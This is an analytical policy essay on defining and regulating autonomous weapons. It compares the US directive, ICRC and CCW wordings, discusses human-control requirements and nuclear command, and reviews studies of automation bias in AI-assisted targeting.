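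The CCW group instead made loss of life part of its description. Lundgren and Wood consider the result far too broad, because even a system that shoots only at missiles can kill people if the debris falls on houses. They think lethality depends mostly on how an object is used, since even a hammer can be lethal, and that a definition should cover only weapons designed to kill.

States had considered this option. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's last day, the chair recorded that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, including the manner of engagement. He added that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function.

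If the definition depends on purpose, a manufacturer can declare that its drone is for attacking vehicles, even though the same camera and explosive would work against people. But if it depends on capability, it also covers defensive guns that hardly anyone wants to ban. A broad definition based on capability therefore suits rules about testing and supervision, which a navy could follow without giving up its guns, much better than it suits a prohibition.

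The ICRC's phrase "designed or used" is a better model for a ban because it covers both a weapon built to target people and an anti-vehicle weapon used against them. Lundgren and Wood object to definitions that depend on the purpose of a deployment. Under such a definition, an armed drone on a reconnaissance flight would not count as an autonomous weapon until its supervisors switched it to strike mode. That is a fault in a definition meant to classify weapons, but it matters less in a ban on conduct, which only has to apply when someone uses the drone against people.

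### How much autonomy is too much

A ban could also apply only to very advanced machines. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence defined autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and declared that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and didn't intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood think the definition helped the ministry make that declaration. The ministry has since softened the definition. A ban with such a high threshold would be easy to obey because states would be giving up weapons that nobody had. Drones that choose their own targets would remain legal.

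Drafters might instead single out weapons that keep learning after release. Lundgren and Wood expect that these would usually be unlawful already, because a weapon that can rewrite its own program in the field has not been tested in the form in which it fights. They object to including such learning in the general definition, since this would settle the legal debate in advance, but they think this class may be worth banning pre-emptively. The ban would clarify existing law, but it would not affect a drone that selects people using fixed software.

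The ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons is also ambiguous, because a weapon can be predictable in one way and unpredictable in another. A munition that homes on radar signals may behave exactly as its manual describes and attack the first emitter that matches its library, but its user still doesn't know which radar that will be or who will be standing next to it. If "unpredictable" refers to how a weapon works, the ban would not cover this munition. If it refers to who or what the weapon will hit, the ban would cover nearly every autonomous weapon, including those that the ICRC would only regulate. The first meaning must be the intended one, and a treaty should say so. With that meaning, however, the ban gets weaker as testing improves, as does the similar argument from unreliability.

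### When the software is somewhere else

All these definitions suggest a single object that finds a target and attacks it, but in current wars the work is often divided. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that Ukraine uses around 400 types of drones and that its Delta software combines information from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians into one picture. CSIS expects such software to eventually handle every step from detecting a target to choosing the weapon that strikes it.

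CSIS argues that software that assigns targets and determines when to strike them is selecting and engaging targets as the Pentagon's own directive defines it. The directive's definition depends on the human's role in targeting, not on what the system is made of. Officials nevertheless apply the directive mainly to drones and munitions, so its safeguards don't cover the part of the system that makes the choice. CSIS would extend the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether "embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one". It wants the United States to build such software faster, with proper testing, rather than ban it.

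The loophole described in the argument is real. Suppose a program on a server picks a truck and sends its coordinates to a drone, which flies there and explodes. Someone who examined the two separately could conclude that neither is an autonomous weapon, because the drone didn't select the target and the server isn't a weapon. Yet together they chose a target and killed the truck's driver without any human involvement.

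CSIS's wording closes this loophole, and so might a phrase from the CCW negotiations. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's expert group (the GGE on LAWS), described a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. A server and a drone that work together fit this description even if they are hundreds of kilometres apart. Lundgren and Wood note that NATO's glossary goes further and counts all related equipment, services and personnel as part of a weapon system.

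CSIS overstates what its definition covers, though. It says the directive would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. Software that only recommends targets can lead to a kill, but if an officer has to approve each strike, a human intervenes and the software falls outside the definition. No definition of an autonomous weapon determines whether the officer's approval is a meaningful check.

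A broad definition can also cover too much. Lundgren and Wood give the example of a propaganda chatbot that picks foreign internet users and sends them messages. On a loose reading of the Pentagon's definition, the chatbot selects and engages targets. A ban can exclude it by applying only to systems that use force.

### Eight cases

The table applies each wording to eight systems. It assumes that the ship's gun is in automatic mode, that a person approves the targets the software nominates, and that the police robot picks and shoots suspects by itself. "Inside" means only that the wording covers the system, because none of the Pentagon's definition, the CCW text and the base definition is a ban.

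| Case | US directive (2023) | Red Cross proposal | CCW text (2026) | Base definition (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Excluded by name | Banned, on a literal reading | Arguable, since a pressure plate may not "identify" anything | Probably inside |
| Ship's close-in defence gun | Inside, as operator-supervised | Legal within limits | Inside, since it can shoot down a crewed aircraft | Inside |
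| Radar-homing loitering munition | Inside | Legal within limits, against military radars | Inside, since it can kill the radar's crew | Inside |
| Drone that finishes its attack after losing its link | Outside, as semi-autonomous | Outside | Outside, if the pilot picked the target | Outside |
| Software that nominates targets | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Armed police robot | Fits the definition, but the directive doesn't bind police | Fits the ban, if the treaty covers policing | Fits the description, but the CCW covers armed conflict | Inside |
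| Software that ranks patients for life support | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside, as it is not a weapon |
| Self-driving car in an unavoidable crash | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside, as it is not a weapon |

CSIS's wording would change the software row only if the software could order strikes without anyone's approval.

Landmines show how much the scope of a prohibition depends on its exclusions. A mine kills whoever steps on it without human intervention, so it fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, but the directive separately excludes mines. Lundgren and Wood observe that definitions like the Pentagon's include landmines, and they intend their own to be about as broad. If a drafter bans autonomous weapons without mentioning mines, lawyers will have to argue over whether the ban covers them.

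The ship's gun has several modes. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticizes the Pentagon's definitions because many existing weapons meet more than one of them, depending on the mode, and gives the example of a land-based system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. The directive partly deals with this by treating any weapon with an autonomous mode as autonomous for review. A ban could not simply copy this approach, because a navy would lose a gun it normally uses with a human approving each shot.

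The issue is not new. Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy, a radar-homing munition, could find and destroy radar emitters by itself from the early 1990s, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The ICRC would allow it, but a strict ban on machines deciding to kill people would forbid using it against a radar with a crew.

The last three cases apply the rule outside war. A police robot that picks out a person and shoots him does what the ban is meant to prevent, whether or not there is a war. Yet the Pentagon's directive binds only the Department of Defense, and the CCW group's 2025 draft opened with a bracketed phrase confining it to the scope of the CCW. A state that wants to cover its police would need a separate treaty or a domestic law. That treaty or law should probably leave out the word "lethal", since otherwise a police force could claim that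 the ban doesn't apply to a robot that fires only rubber bullets. The Pentagon's directive already covers non-lethal force.

The wording can also be too broad. A rule that no machine may "decide to end a human life" could cover software used in hospitals and cars. If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients, a program that ranks them may determine who dies. If a self-driving car can't stop in time, its software may steer towards one person to avoid hitting five. The car maker might have no way to comply with the rule, because braking straight ahead would also be a programmed response that kills someone.

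These cases differ from the police robot because nobody is using force against the people who die. A ban on machines selecting people as targets of force would therefore cover the police robot but not the ventilator or the car. Lundgren and Wood, however, imagine an insurgent who disables a car's crash-avoidance system and sends it at the gates of a military base. They would say he was using the car as an autonomous weapon, though it was not built as one. A ban on weapons "designed or used" to target people would cover such a car if he sent it to find and run down soldiers. Hospitals may still need a rule about who makes the final choice, but that rule would need separate reasons and wording.

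### Moving the decision to an earlier human act

Before a machine attacks, people have written its software, described its targets and launched the weapon. A government accused of letting a machine choose its victims can nearly always point to one of these acts and say that a person made the choice then.

The room to argue that a weapon falls outside the ban comes mostly from the exceptions, not the basic definitions. Under the Pentagon's wording, only what a weapon can do after activation counts, so it doesn't matter how carefully someone programmed it beforehand. But many homing missiles attack without further intervention, and drafters who don't want to ban them need an exception for targets that a human has already selected. An owner who wants to keep a weapon out of the ban then has to argue that some earlier act amounted to selecting the target.

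The Pentagon exempts semi-autonomous weapons from its special review. Gubrud (2015) criticised the original 2012 directive because this exemption allowed weapons intended to kill people to go ahead without that review. The current directive still defines the class generously. It includes some missiles that start looking for a target only after launch, provided the crew's procedures "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the seeker's view will be those an operator selected. The directive gives no minimum probability, so an operator who fires at the place where an enemy ship ought to be counts as having selected the ship, even though the missile will attack whatever matching ship it finds there.

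Launching, programming and setting criteria are different acts, and it helps to see how gradually one can slide into another. Suppose an officer wants drones to destroy enemy trucks. She could give any of these orders:

- Attack the six trucks that I have marked on the live video.
- Attack the six trucks that were on this road at noon.
- Attack any truck on this road before two o'clock.
- Attack any military truck in the district today.

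After each order, the officer can say that she chose the target. For the first order, she could have listed every target before launch. The second is an intermediate case, because she knows which trucks she means but the drones have to find them again. In the last two, she describes only a class of targets, and she could not have listed them before launch because the list depends on what the drones find.

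The CCW chair drew nearly the same line. An exception in the text refers to a "specific group of targets". He recorded that this means a grouping, such as a particular formation, that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. If they only set a category and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system still fits the description. On this reading, the officer's drones still fit it under her last two orders. The reading also seems to exclude choices by engineers, who don't plan or carry out the attack, so a library of targets installed at the factory would not count as a human selection.

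This is the best protection against relocation in any of the four wordings, but it has several weaknesses. One is that a group can be large. If the officer marks a formation of 40 soldiers and sends a drone with one explosive charge, the drone chooses which soldier dies. The Pentagon's directive expressly lets semi-autonomous weapons prioritise among selected targets. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which struck Russian airfields in June 2025, worked similarly. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could identify and prioritise targets even after losing the radio signal.

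The legal standing of the chair's reading is also uncertain. He gave it orally on the last day, a few hours before the group was due to adopt the text. At the same meeting, Türkiye put on record that it regarded the characterisation as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. It added that another paragraph, 36(d), does not preclude autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". Its examples were self-protection and navigation. Navigation is harmless enough, but "attack any military truck in the district today" is also a mission parameter. Türkiye could join the consensus on the understanding that an earlier authorisation can be enough, while Austria joined it believing that humans must always remain in control. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, Austria's delegate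 later complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes to the text at the last minute.

The ICRC's ban on targeting people is harder to evade by setting the targeting criteria in advance. A weapon that finds people by matching them to a profile is illegal no matter who wrote the profile or when. To get around the ban, an owner would have to claim that the weapon targets objects. Some Ukrainian drones already have guidance software trained to recognise motorcycles, and blowing up a moving motorcycle also hits its rider. A drone that homes on radio signals could have a soldier's handset as its official target. The words "designed or used to target humans directly" might cover both drones, but an owner could argue that neither targets humans "directly".

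A stricter clause could combine the best parts of these texts. It might prohibit a weapon from using its sensors to direct force at a person, or at an object with people on board, unless someone planning or carrying out that attack has individually picked out the target and the weapon has tracked it continuously since. The clause would allow the jammed drone, which follows a vehicle its pilot marked. It would forbid the drone with the photograph, the search for the scattered trucks, the mine, and the drone that picks one soldier out of 40. It wouldn't affect an ordinary artillery shell, which has no sensor for choosing a target.

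Under such a prohibition, navies would lose missiles that find a crewed ship only after launch, and could no longer let a ship's gun fire automatically at a crewed aircraft. States have relied on such weapons for decades and would probably demand exceptions, each of which would give the weapons' owners another chance to shift where the decision is made.

Even this clause wouldn't prevent relocation completely. Suppose targeting software puts 300 vehicles on a screen, each already tracked by a drone, and an officer approves them all with one click. She is carrying out the attack, every vehicle is on her list, and no drone has lost sight of its target. Under the clause's wording, she has picked out 300 targets, though she may not have looked at any of them. To exclude this kind of approval, the drafters would have to say what a person must know and do before her choice counts, which would make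 the clause a human-decision rule.

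## Requiring a human decision instead

A human-decision rule must specify what a person has to know and do before anyone uses lethal force. Otherwise, an officer who approves attacks on 300 vehicles with one click would satisfy it. The best-known attempt comes from Article 36 (2016), a British group that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons and coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The group starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control.

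A gunner can have control, in this sense, over a shell that he can't steer or call back. During the CCW expert group's last week of talks, the ICRC's delegate said that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, and not necessarily the weapon itself, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, one of the people who first developed the concept similarly describes control as a set of processes and rules.

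### The parts of a human decision

Someone has to know what the attack is for, how the weapon behaves, and who or what is near the target. For a drone sent after a truck, this includes which shapes its software accepts as a truck, how far the explosion throws fragments, and whether people live beside the road. In a large headquarters, several people may each know only some of these facts. Article 36 accepts this, but insists that the facts be brought together at some point so that someone can make an informed judgement. A drafter should name that person. Otherwise an army could show that every fact was known to someone, even if no one person knew them all.

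The person also needs time to judge, and the judgement must not be too old. An officer who studies a road for an hour has had plenty of time, but if the drone arrives the next day, her information is out of date. A fixed minimum time for judging would be easy to check, but no single number suits both a bunker that analysts have watched for a week and a missile that will hit in 20 seconds. Singapore's delegate objected to wording that would have humans retain the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, arguing that in air defence nobody could intervene meaningfully in the few seconds available.

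A rule that requires a human decision can easily overlook that person's authority to refuse. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS calls for a responsible chain of command and for a human to assess the legal obligations, but it doesn't give that human the power to stop the attack. A later proposal by the chair would have let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined that the use would be lawful. Pakistan's delegate warned that this determination could then replace the control. A state could decide in good faith that a weapon's use would be lawful, whether or not anyone could restrain the weapon. He distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A strict rule would let the named person refuse without a superior's permission and would treat silence as a refusal.

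A further requirement is a deliberate human act for each attack, which depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose an officer tells her drones to destroy any truck on a road before two o'clock, and they destroy nine. She may have authorised one attack or nine. Article 36 accepts that one attack can include several strikes on several objects, but argues that an attack must be limited in space, time and purpose. If commanders judged only the whole operation, they could approve one that looked lawful overall but contained many unlawful strikes. Article 36 fears that autonomous weapons will encourage armies to stretch the word "attack" to cover whole operations.

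Norway's delegate suggested capping the number of engagements a weapon can carry out before someone must authorise more. With a cap of three, attacking the nine trucks would require three authorisations. The chair had dropped an explicit reference to the number of engagements, and Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC were among those who wanted it back. An authorisation also means little if the weapon can change its terms. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) therefore urged states to keep a provision that only a human may change a weapon's targets and mission. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate international humanitarian law.

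Limits on area and duration matter because they determine how much can happen that the officer didn't foresee. Suppose four new civilian vehicles an hour appear in each square kilometre of a district after launch. A drone that searches one square kilometre for 15 minutes will meet one of them on average, and a drone that searches ten square kilometres for two hours will meet 80. The numbers would be lower at sea, and Article 36 agrees that a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area of land. The CCW drafts call for such limits but set no figures, as the ICRC's delegate pointed out.

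The last component is the ability to abort. The December 2025 draft asks states to ensure that these weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" that they have a mechanism such as self-destruction. Because of "and/or", a drone with a self-destruct timer would comply even if nobody could call it back. This is reasonable for a ten-second flight but not for a ten-hour one, during which a school bus might park beside the target. Norway argued that a judgement before activation is not always enough, because the law requires commanders to reassess when circumstances change. Drafters could let a timer replace the ability to abort only for flights below a stated duration.

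### Three formulas

Meaningful human control combines most of these components. Article 36, Human Rights Watch and other campaigners support it. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that nobody can be meaningfully accountable without it. It permits autonomous weapons if the user understands them and keeps their task narrow enough. Its weakness is that nobody has agreed how much control is meaningful. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* concludes that it has yet to provide a clear and enforceable standard. Article 36 replies, correctly, that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until states spelled out the components. But states have discussed the components for ten years and still disagree about whether they are obligations or examples.

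The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses a looser formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticizes the revision for repeating the phrase from 2012 without making it clearer. The directive does contain some of the components. For example, a weapon must complete its engagements within a period and area consistent with its commander's intentions, or else stop or request more input. But the commander may intend a very long period and a very large area.

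Per-attack approval, the simplest formula, requires a person to approve each target shortly before the weapon attacks it. In *Terminating the Terminator* (2013), the ethicist Wendell Wallach supported a version of it for offensive strikes that harm people.

American policy does not require a human to authorise every engagement, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, although many people believe it does. The paper says that a US Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements was "simply wrong" when he said in 2021 that policy required a human to authorise each one at some point. The words "human in the loop" don't appear in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, confirms in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the omission was intentional.

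The directive's own logic leads to the same conclusion. It requires autonomous weapons, which by definition choose their targets without further input from an operator, to allow appropriate levels of human judgment. If this meant that an operator had to approve each target, the directive would prohibit the weapons it regulates. The judgment can therefore come before activation.

Horowitz gives the example of the Phalanx, a gun that has defended American ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when too many missiles arrive at once. In his view, the commander who authorised the gun and the operator who turned on the automatic mode both exercised judgement. He applies the same reasoning to a future missile that would look for an enemy aircraft after launch, when nobody could overrule it, and to a robotic aircraft with orders to attack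 enemy bombers.

The directive doesn't always require a human on the loop either. The 2023 revision exempts some defensive weapons from senior review even if their supervisor is elsewhere on a network. Breaking Defense notes that such a weapon may still fire if the network fails and nobody on site is supervising it. This could save a base whose communications the enemy has jammed, but the weapon could also kill people by firing in error, as Patriot air-defence launchers did in 2003.

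The United States rejects "meaningful human control" because, in Horowitz's words, it implies "an unrealistic level of human supervision" that many existing weapons don't meet. This is a fair objection to requiring approval for each attack, but a weaker one to Article 36's version, which doesn't require continuous supervision. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, agrees that the Pentagon should stop using the loop as its test, but wants it to ask how, and how far, humans keep control. The main disagreement is over whether a judgement before launch is always enough. Israel's delegate said that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its settings and mission planning, and objected to wording that might require a human determination for each use. Norway and Pakistan wanted people to remain able to act on a later judgement if the law requires one.

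The text that states adopted in September 2026 refers to "control and human judgment", where earlier drafts had "human judgement and control". Pakistan's delegate had warned that without "human" before "control", people might conclude that a machine could control itself. Israel preferred the new order because the old one suggested continuous supervision. Russia, which also joined the consensus, told a later meeting that each state should choose its own forms of human control, according to the United Nations transcript.

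The table applies the formulas to five attacks.

| Attack | Meaningful human control | Appropriate human judgment (US) | Per-attack approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone loses its link seconds after the pilot marks an occupied vehicle | Allowed, if the pilot knew enough about the target | Allowed | Allowed |
| A ship's gun fires automatically at a salvo of missiles | Probably allowed, because the task is short and narrow | Allowed | Forbidden |
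| A missile looks for an enemy aircraft after launch | Depends on what else is flying there | Allowed, after testing and any required review | Forbidden |
| Drones hunt any military truck in a district for a day | Probably forbidden | Possible, after testing and senior review | Forbidden |
| An officer approves 300 vehicles with one click | Forbidden | Unclear, because "appropriate" has no minimum | Allowed, unless the rule also demands knowledge and time |

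Per-attack approval is the strictest formula in three of the rows but more lenient than meaningful human control in the last. It regulates when a person acts, but not how well she understands what she is doing.

### How the rule differs from a ban

Here, the machine-decision ban is the strict clause from the previous section, which prohibits weapons from choosing a person, or an object with people on board, as a target. The human-decision rule requires meaningful human control.

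The ban and the human-decision rule leave different weapons legal. The ban would permit the officer's 300 approvals, since she formally picked each vehicle, but the rule would not. The ban would forbid a drone that searches a small, well-watched trench for ten minutes and attacks any soldier it finds, but the rule might permit it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the draft's provisions on human control, but also calls for a separate prohibition on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". That prohibition would be unnecessary if human control already ruled out such weapons.

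The two rules also require different evidence. To show a breach of the ban, an accuser needs evidence about the machine, such as software or a log showing that it chose the target. To show compliance with the human-decision rule, the user needs evidence about a person: what was on her screen, how long she had, and whether she could have refused. A log can record that she waited 40 seconds, but not whether she was thinking about the target. The ban is therefore easier to check in principle, although software is easy to change.

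Governments can get around the ban by claiming that some earlier human act selected the target. The human-decision rule is more likely to weaken without anyone openly breaking it, as each decision covers a larger attack or the person making it understands less. Article 36 adds that national reviews of new weapons are a poor safeguard, because the weapons under review may change the standard reviewers apply.

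The ban and the human-decision rule would affect armed forces differently. The ban would take away weapons that hunt people or crewed vehicles when communications fail, but armed forces could still shoot down missiles automatically. The human-decision rule requires staff, time and communications, and how much of each depends on how strict the rule is. If an officer needs 30 seconds per target, she can judge 120 an hour. A force whose drones find 1,200 targets an hour would need ten such officers, all with working communications links. It would need far fewer if one decision could cover a whole formation.

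As machines improve, the ban keeps its meaning, but it requires states to give up more accurate weapons, so they have more reason to abandon it. The human-decision rule can loosen without anyone amending it, because predictability is one of Article 36's elements of control. In the earlier example, suppose the drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a military truck. The 15-minute search of one square kilometre then leads to an average of 0.01 wrongful attacks, and the two-hour search of ten square kilometres leads to 0.8. If engineers reduce the error rate to one in 8,000, the longer search also leads to 0.01. A commander could then argue that she controls the longer search as well as she used to control the shorter one. A rule requiring approval for each attack would not loosen in this way, but approval might become a formality, since an officer who almost never finds an error has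 little reason to keep looking.

### Whether the two are equivalent

Supporters often treat banning machines from deciding to kill and requiring a human decision as the same thing. Wallach moves directly from the principle that machines can never make life-and-death decisions to the requirement that a responsible human always be in the loop. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* claims more cautiously that requiring human control would eliminate many of the problems of fully autonomous weapons.

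Requiring a human decision would be equivalent to prohibiting a machine decision only if exactly one of the two, a human or a machine, decided on every killing. When a commander draws a boundary on a map and lets software choose the victims, both make the decision. If a driver dies because of an engineer's default setting, arguably neither a human nor a machine decided to kill the driver.

A drafter could remove the first kind of case by requiring a human to decide on each individual who dies. Software would then have no victims left to choose, so any attack that complied with the human-decision rule would also comply with the ban. But no army would accept this rule, because it would also outlaw firing artillery at a trench when the gunners don't know who is inside. If the rule instead allows a human to decide on a group or a place, software can choose among the people there, and an attack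 can comply with the rule while violating the ban.

A prohibition and a requirement for human control also take effect at different times. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) pointed out that the draft directed states to ensure human judgement and control but did not explicitly prohibit weapons that inherently lack it. A state might therefore be able to build and store such weapons without breaking the rule until it used them. According to Human Rights Watch, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that would both require meaningful human control over the use of force and prohibit weapons that operate without it. The best combination is probably a ban on weapons that select people and a human-control requirement for everything else, including remotely operated weapons.

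### Nuclear weapons

Governments that disagree about drones have found it easier to agree that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, the US promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical" to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon left this language out of its directive on autonomous weapons. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

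Horowitz thinks the stricter language makes sense here because of the weapons' unique destructive power. The rule is also easy to follow, since a president would make very few such decisions, whereas a brigade may attack hundreds of vehicles in a week. Leaders have a selfish reason to comply too, because no president wants a subordinate or a computer to start a nuclear war without them. The word "informing" is the difficult part. If software wrongly reports incoming missiles and the president has ten minutes to respond, a human makes the decision, but without the knowledge and time that meaningful control requires.

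In 2025 the UN General Assembly went further than the Lima statement by demanding that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" for them, including systems that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons or are widely believed to: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons, did not vote against it.

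The UN's account gives no reasons for these votes, but the resolution's wording suggests two. First, the resolution covers whole systems, while the Lima statement concerns only the decision to use the weapons. A government could insist that a president decides on any launch and still want software to route messages or sort radar signals without a person overseeing every step. The American promise of 2022 is also broad, but it lets the United States judge which actions are "critical". Second, the resolution links human control to the elimination of nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers generally resist demands from the Assembly about their arsenals.

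Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States also voted against two other resolutions that day, on military AI and on autonomous weapons, which passed with 167 and 164 votes in favour. Their opposition therefore extended beyond nuclear command. France and the United Kingdom opposed neither of those resolutions, so they probably objected to what the resolution on nuclear command would mean for their nuclear forces.

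## Testing whether human approval is a real decision

A log can't show whether an officer thought about a target before approving it, so a test of her approval has to start from how people treat advice from machines. People can be prone to accepting a machine's output when other evidence should lead them to reject it (automation bias), or to rejecting its advice even when it is better than their own judgement (algorithm aversion).

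### How approval becomes a formality

Software can propose targets much faster than people can check them. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, contrasts a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. The staff may also shrink. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that an American corps using the Maven Smart System, which finds targets in sensor data, needed only 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. A smaller staff presumably leaves fewer people in a position to notice mistakes.

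Time pressure makes people rely more on the machine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with AI advice in pathology, participants gave the AI's suggestions more weight when they worked against a countdown, and wrong suggestions did more damage. But time pressure hurt overall performance less with AI than without it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI, found that participants short of time cared more about finishing the task than about understanding how the AI had produced its output. Some didn't notice at the time that they had stopped checking, so reviewers' own reports that they pay attention are weak evidence that they do.

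A reviewer with plenty of time may still see only what the software passes on. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI moves sensing, targeting and parts of the judgement into the system. If the software links a phone to a fighter but omits that he gave it to his brother last week, nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to ask. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), who says he used to work with military analysts, writes that when people passed the information along, enough stray detail came through to make an analyst cautious.

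Colleagues may stop catching each other's mistakes too. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes an experiment in which some flight crews received automated cues and others used only a paper checklist. When the cues were wrong, the crews with them made more of the corresponding errors and talked less with one another before deciding.

Fear of blame may also discourage refusals. An officer who overrules the software will have to explain herself if the man she spared later kills someone, but if she approves a wrong target, she can say that the system recommended it. There is less evidence for this worry. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, which should favour an officer who declines to strike. But a headquarters that counts missed targets and rarely learns of wrongful deaths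 could easily reverse that incentive.

### Experiments on people who receive advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an early benchmark, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they played ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds per aircraft and some of its features hidden. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs.

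They changed 23% of their answers. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People who had failed every practice round also switched more often, in over 25% of the AI rounds, compared with 18% for people with perfect practice scores. These rates measure influence more than bias, because they also count people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one.

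To measure this bias, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0%. Both rates are low partly because the total includes rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice, their statistical model puts the rates at 8.3% and 18.2%.

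They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion much more common than automation bias. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet from the start, so a cadet who kept an answer the AI had just confirmed would count as having rejected its advice. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, four of nine conditions, so about 524).

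The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is better supported. It persisted when Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores and background in AI. Military training may explain it, but the researchers can't prove that, and the two surveys were three years apart. The cadets also rightly considered how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference.

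*Black Box Warfare* (2026) found evidence against automation bias in a much larger military sample. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if they expected heavy civilian harm. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. An important one here is that the experiment compared trust in two sources, and people can trust software less than their colleagues and still trust both too much. The added detail made participants less averse to the software, but that is clearly good only if the additional strikes they approved were lawful.

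*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, the 135 participants in the laboratory reversed their identification in 58% of cases, and the 423 online participants in 67%. After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. The robot had told all participants that it could be wrong. Participants changed their minds nearly as often when a machine showed its verdict in a text box as when a talking humanoid disagreed with them.

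The cadets could compare a picture of the aircraft with a guide to its features. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of the flashing images, and on average they were about 55% confident in it. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 8% and 67%. It makes some sense for people relying on such a memory to defer to a robot that seems competent. People resist bad advice when they can check it, so a reviewer's evidence may matter more than her character.

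In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. This is discouraging for any plan to let software handle the clear targets and send the doubtful ones to a person. But the questions were hard, and even people who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 29% of the time.

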